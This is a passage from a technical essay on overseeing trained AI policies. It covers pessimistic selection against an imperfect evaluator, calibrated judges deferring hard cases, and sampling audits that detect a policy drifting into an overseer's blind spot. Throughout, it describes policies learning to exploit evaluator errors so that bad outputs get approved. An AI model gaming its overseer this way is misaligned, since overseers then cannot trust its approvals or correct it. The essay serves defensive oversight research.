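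The same cap applies to good outputs. In the hardest row of the earlier table, 0.1% of the policy's outputs were good and approved, and 0.5% were false approvals. Selecting on approval with unlimited samples returns a false approval 83% of the time and a good output 17% of the time. With β = 0.1, pessimism returns a false approval 5.5% of the time and a good output 1.1% of the time. The rest of the time, it returns an output that the overseer rejects. Harm and benefit both fall by a factor of 15, and five in six approved outputs are still bad.

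Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the loss is at most

√(C·ε²) + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² the evaluator's mean squared error. The best choice, β = √(ε²/C), makes all three terms equal and matches the minimum loss that no method can avoid. It depends on two quantities that developers usually don't know. Even so, in the experiments on school mathematics, accuracy under pessimism stayed nearly level or rose as N grew, where best-of-N eventually declined. The guarantee is therefore that extra computing power won't make things worse beyond a fixed point. How bad that point is still depends on the blind spot.

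### Deferring the cases a judge is unsure about

Many systems let a judge pass difficult cases to someone more capable. This works well if the judge can identify those cases, and developers often check that by testing whether its confidence is calibrated. Casacuberta and colleagues define global calibration as a condition on averages over the whole population, so a judge can meet it and still be miscalibrated within a particular group.

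Suppose two judges are always right on ordinary changes and at chance on the 2% that are interaction changes. The first reports 100% confidence on ordinary changes and 50% on interaction changes, so deferring everything below 90% sends 2% of cases to the stronger reviewer and removes every error. The second reports 99% confidence on everything. It is also perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 99% of cases, but the same threshold defers nothing and all its errors remain.

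If some judge in the class can recognise the region, the correction process behind the lemma moves its predictor to 1/2 there, and a developer who built such a predictor could defer on that region. If no judge in the class can, as with the 100 outputs that all had p = 0.9, confidence is the same inside the region and outside it, so no threshold separates the two.

Calibration also holds only on the base distribution. If a policy shifts until half of its outputs are interaction changes, the second judge's accuracy falls to 75%, but it still reports 99% confidence. The first judge would defer half of all cases, up from 2%. That would create much more work, but the developer could tell from the increase that the policy had changed.

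### Auditing what the policy now produces

An audit checks a sample of the overseer's verdicts against better ones. If the overseer's error rate is 1%, a random audit of 300 cases from the base distribution finds about three errors and has a 5% chance of finding none. Even if all three errors involve interaction changes, three cases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when the region has no simple description. The audit therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the average error rate but almost no information about how concentrated the errors are. That estimate is enough only if there is a self-reduction, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, to turn good average accuracy into good accuracy on every case.

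Sampling the trained policy's current outputs is far more informative. The overseer errs on half of the outputs in the region, so the expected number of errors in a sample of 300 is correspondingly higher.

| Share of the policy's outputs in the region | Expected errors in 300 outputs |
|---|---|
| 2% (as in the base distribution) | 3 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 75 |
| 100% | 150 |

If nothing has changed, an audit will find nine or more errors only about 0.4% of the time. If the policy has moved far enough that the region makes up 10% of its outputs, the audit will find nine or more errors over 95% of the time. The errors will also have something in common, if there is anything to find, because the policy must have produced them systematically.

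These counts assume that the auditor knows the right answers. Suppose the overseer reads only A, the policy submits only interaction changes, and an auditor checks 300 of them. The overseer makes about 150 errors, whether the policy still varies both formats at random or has learned to leave A's format unchanged. But the number of errors the auditor reports depends on what material the auditor has read.

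| Auditor | Both formats vary | Policy leaves A's format alone |
|---|---|---|
| reads A, same rule as the overseer | reports no errors | reports no errors |
| reads B | reports 150, of which 75 are real | reports 150, all real |
| reads both components | reports 150, all real | reports 150, all real |

The auditor therefore generally has to be stronger than the class. An auditor from within the class is also at chance on the region, and in the middle row, first column, half of the errors it reports are false alarms and it misses 75 real ones. There are two partial exceptions. A jump in disagreement between two judges of the same class, here from 1% of outputs to 50%, shows that the policy has shifted even when neither judge can tell which of them is right. Once a policy has adapted to one overseer's mistakes, a different judge from the same class may also be able to detect all of them. Neither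 exception is safe to rely on, because judges who share their errors will agree.

Auditors can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Christiano estimated that one person generating a test question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and that with a little deliberate selection they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. He was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer. A region that covers 2% of ordinary cases is much easier to find, since a searcher would land in it about once every 50 tries. The difficulty is recognizing the failures, which again requires someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones in that region.

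A stronger auditor takes too long per review to serve as the overseer. If each careful review takes 100 minutes, an audit of 300 outputs takes 500 hours, and the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes. If the developer tried to get more use from these reviews by adding the auditor's verdicts to the training reward, the policy would also learn from the auditor's approvals, including any false ones. The next audit by the same auditor would then be weaker evidence that the policy had stayed out of a blind spot.
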